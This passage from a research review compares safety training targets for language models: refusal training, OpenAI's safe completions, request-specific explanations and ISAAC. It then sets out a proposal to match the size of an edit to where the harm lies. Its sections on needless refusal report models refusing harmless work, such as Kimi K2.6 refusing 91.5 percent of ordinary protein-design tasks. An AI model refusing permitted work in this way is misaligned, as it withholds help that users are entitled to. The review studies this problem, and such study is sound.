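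Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed safe completions as an alternative to training models to refuse. Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply fully or decline, which makes its behavior depend heavily on phrasing. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when a question about igniting fireworks material sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter version of the same question.

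Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In a supervised stage, a reasoning model reads the safety policy for the topic and chooses among three responses:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless;
- a high-level answer without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it;
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

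A reinforcement learning stage then rewards each answer with

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives. A serious violation sets $s$ to 0, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for it.

For milder violations, the reward still trades safety against helpfulness. A very helpful answer with a small violation ($h=1$, $s=0.8$) earns 0.8, while a fully safe but less helpful one ($h=0.7$, $s=1$) earns 0.7, so the formula strictly limits only serious harm. It also has no term for how closely an answer follows a draft.

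To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior from real ChatGPT use. The remaining helpfulness judgments were ties.

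| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe completions | Judged more helpful: refusal training | Judged more helpful: safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In a larger automatic evaluation of the matching models, safe completions improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a small drop on malicious requests about illicit behavior. For malicious requests overall, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain arises because the scale gives a plain refusal the lowest score.

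The remaining failures were also less serious. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 42.7 percent of o3's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. These results are good evidence that a replacement can help the user more than a refusal does without being less safe. Nobody revised drafts in these experiments, so the results don't show whether an edit would have done better.

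Later work casts doubt on the high-level answer. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models the same 115 tasks in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions, and sorted the answers to the ambiguous ones by type. Of the high-level answers to the risky question, 58 percent were unsafe, compared with 52 percent of direct answers. When a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, 19 percent of the answers were unsafe. The models chose how to respond, so they may have given high-level answers to the riskier questions. Still, a reviser who replaces specifics with generalities can't assume the result is safe. An overview can still point to a system's weak spot, whereas answering a safer task changes what the reader can do with the answer.

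Other researchers prefer to keep the refusal and improve the rest of the response. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as the model writes, so that the response still declines the request but adds an explanation and constructive help.

### Stock refusals and answers that fit the request

The wording of a replacement also affects what a model learns from it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compares stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" with answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 9,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the answers to the harmful prompts. They then trained it further on 10,000 harmless instructions to see how much of the safety lasted. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to harmful test prompts.

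| Answers to harmful prompts in training | After safety training | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Another model's usual safe answers | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| Request-specific explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Safety declined in every case, but least with the request-specific answers. The pattern was similar for Mistral 7B, where the harmful share rose from 23.9 to 86.5 percent for the model trained on stock refusals and from 10.5 to 70.1 percent for the model trained on explanations.

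The researchers think stock refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they are unlike the model's normal writing and hardly depend on the request. Safety tended to last longer when the new answers were more probable under the original model, although the link was weak across all settings combined. The explanations were also longer than the refusals, and the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the other possible causes. A lightly edited draft would also resemble the model's normal writing, but the study did not include one.

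Request-specific answers also carry a risk that stock refusals avoid. The model trained on explanations gave somewhat specific harmful help less often than the one trained on stock refusals (20.8 against 23.5 percent of test prompts), but it gave highly specific harmful help more often (5.2 against 4.0 percent). The second difference is about 6 answers out of 520, so it may be chance, but a developer who cares most about serious harm would want to check it.

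The researchers also used a harm limit to build the preference pairs described earlier. Only answers below the limit could be preferred, and the researchers chose among those using a combined score for helpfulness and safety. This is similar to the constrained formula, with helpfulness in place of closeness to a draft. After DPO on these pairs, 58.1 percent of Alpaca 7B's answers were harmful, compared with 66.3 percent after DPO on the original dataset's pairs.

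A very small change to the training answers can also matter. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) deleted the stock refusal that opened each safety answer and kept the reasons that followed. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the original answers, fully answered 39 percent of harmless questions that sounded risky, such as how to blow up a balloon. Trained on the shortened answers, it fully answered 71 percent. The figure rose to 80 percent when the reasons named the requested action instead of referring to "such a request".

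Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, but the benefit came with some increase in compliance with harmful requests, which stayed at 2 percent on one test and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. The gain may also depend on how cautious the model was initially. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, models refused only 8 to 10 percent of the same harmless questions regardless of which answers they had learned from, which left little room for improvement.

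Liang and colleagues looked for replacements in existing conversations. Their method, ISAAC, assumes that unsafe replies are rare. It gathers replies to similar messages, groups the ones that mean roughly the same thing, and replaces each original with a reply from one of the larger groups. Using the result to rephrase other models' answers raised the safety score of Llama 3 8B from 48.5 to 58.1 out of 100 and that of GPT-4 from 77.6 to 84.8.

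The ISAAC experiments measured lost content in dialogues where a system helps a user complete a task, with rude replies planted in 4 or 10 percent of the training data. With 4 percent, ISAAC cut unsafe dialogues by at least 69 percent. Task success fell by less than one percentage point for two of the three systems but by up to 5.8 points for the third. With 10 percent, one version of the method nearly doubled the share of unsafe dialogues for the SOLOIST system, from 13.5 to 26.8 percent. Always choosing from the largest group instead reduced the share to 2.5 percent.

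The method fails when the harmful reply is the common one. If most of the hiring advice in a collection were for owners to ask mothers about childcare, ISAAC would treat that advice as the safe choice.

### The cost of changing too much

Refusing a harmless request is the most extreme form of over-modification, since it leaves nothing useful. The problem has shrunk on everyday topics. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on thousands of prompts and reports that the older tests of needless refusal are nearly saturated, so they no longer show much difference between models.

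Needless refusal is still common in specialized fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. On harmless tasks involving ordinary human proteins, the models refused 20 percent of the time on average. Four models never refused, while Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for the version before it. The added caution did not improve results on the riskiest tasks, because the earlier version already refused all of them.

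A model can refuse most high-risk tasks without needlessly refusing many harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7 percent of the riskiest tasks and 3 percent of the harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues point out that some refusals, especially from Anthropic's models, probably come from filters around the model. Better training targets would not fix those refusals.

In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that every kind of refusal made people view the model less favorably than full compliance did. A partial answer, which gave general information without specific steps, had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. These reactions measure satisfaction, not safety, so the finding has to be read alongside Uppaal and colleagues' results on high-level answers.

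### Matching the size of the change to the harm

The evidence so far suggests that the size of a correction should depend on where the harm is. The reviser would change a word when the word is the problem, rework a claim and whatever depends on it when the claim is the problem, and replace the answer when its whole purpose is harmful. Some parts of this proposal have more support than others.

| Where the harm sits | Size of the change | Evidence for it | What is missing |
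|---|---|---|---|
| A word | Word-level edit | In Logacheva and colleagues' tests, a model trained on small human edits kept the meaning far better than other systems | The test sentences were mostly ones that a small edit could fix |
| A claim | Rework the claim and any advice based on it | In Feroz and Kunst's headline experiments, rewritten sentences changed readers' views and word swaps did not | The experiments involved headlines, and no model learned from the edits |
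| The whole answer | Helpful replacement, or refusal with alternatives | Yuan and colleagues found safe completions more helpful than refusals and about as safe or safer | No comparison with edits of the same drafts |

Some existing systems sort cases by other criteria. OpenAI's three responses depend on how much the policy allows the model to say. Campbell and colleagues' router and the legal themes in *Statutory AI* depend on the kind of harm. None of the studies described so far tests a rule that sets the size of the edit by the severity or location of the harm.

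Severity should probably determine how low the limit on harm is and how sure the reviser must be before leaving a passage alone, while the location of the harm determines how far the edit has to reach. Severity is a poor guide to the size of an edit because a dangerous answer might need only one hard-to-find detail removed, while a mild stereotype can run through a whole page and require a complete rewrite. Park's results don't justify using severity to set the size of an edit, since nobody had validated the severity groups.

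An automated editor would be safer if it identified the harm before editing, by asking what the answer would lead someone to do or believe, and chose the size of the edit from that. If it instead tried a word-level edit first and made a larger change only when the result failed a check, it would miss any harm the check didn't detect. The word-level edit of the hiring advice, for example, would pass a rudeness check, so the program would never revise the claim.

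Researchers could test the proposal on a set of ordinary drafts, including many harmless ones. People would mark where any harm lies, and revisers would correct each harmful draft at all three sizes. Researchers could then train copies of the same model on word-level edits only, on replacements only, or on corrections matched to the marked location. They should train another copy on corrections matched to an automatic guess at the location, because a deployed system would have to rely on such guesses. If matching works only with human labels, the problem is finding the harm, and a better formula for edit size would not solve it.
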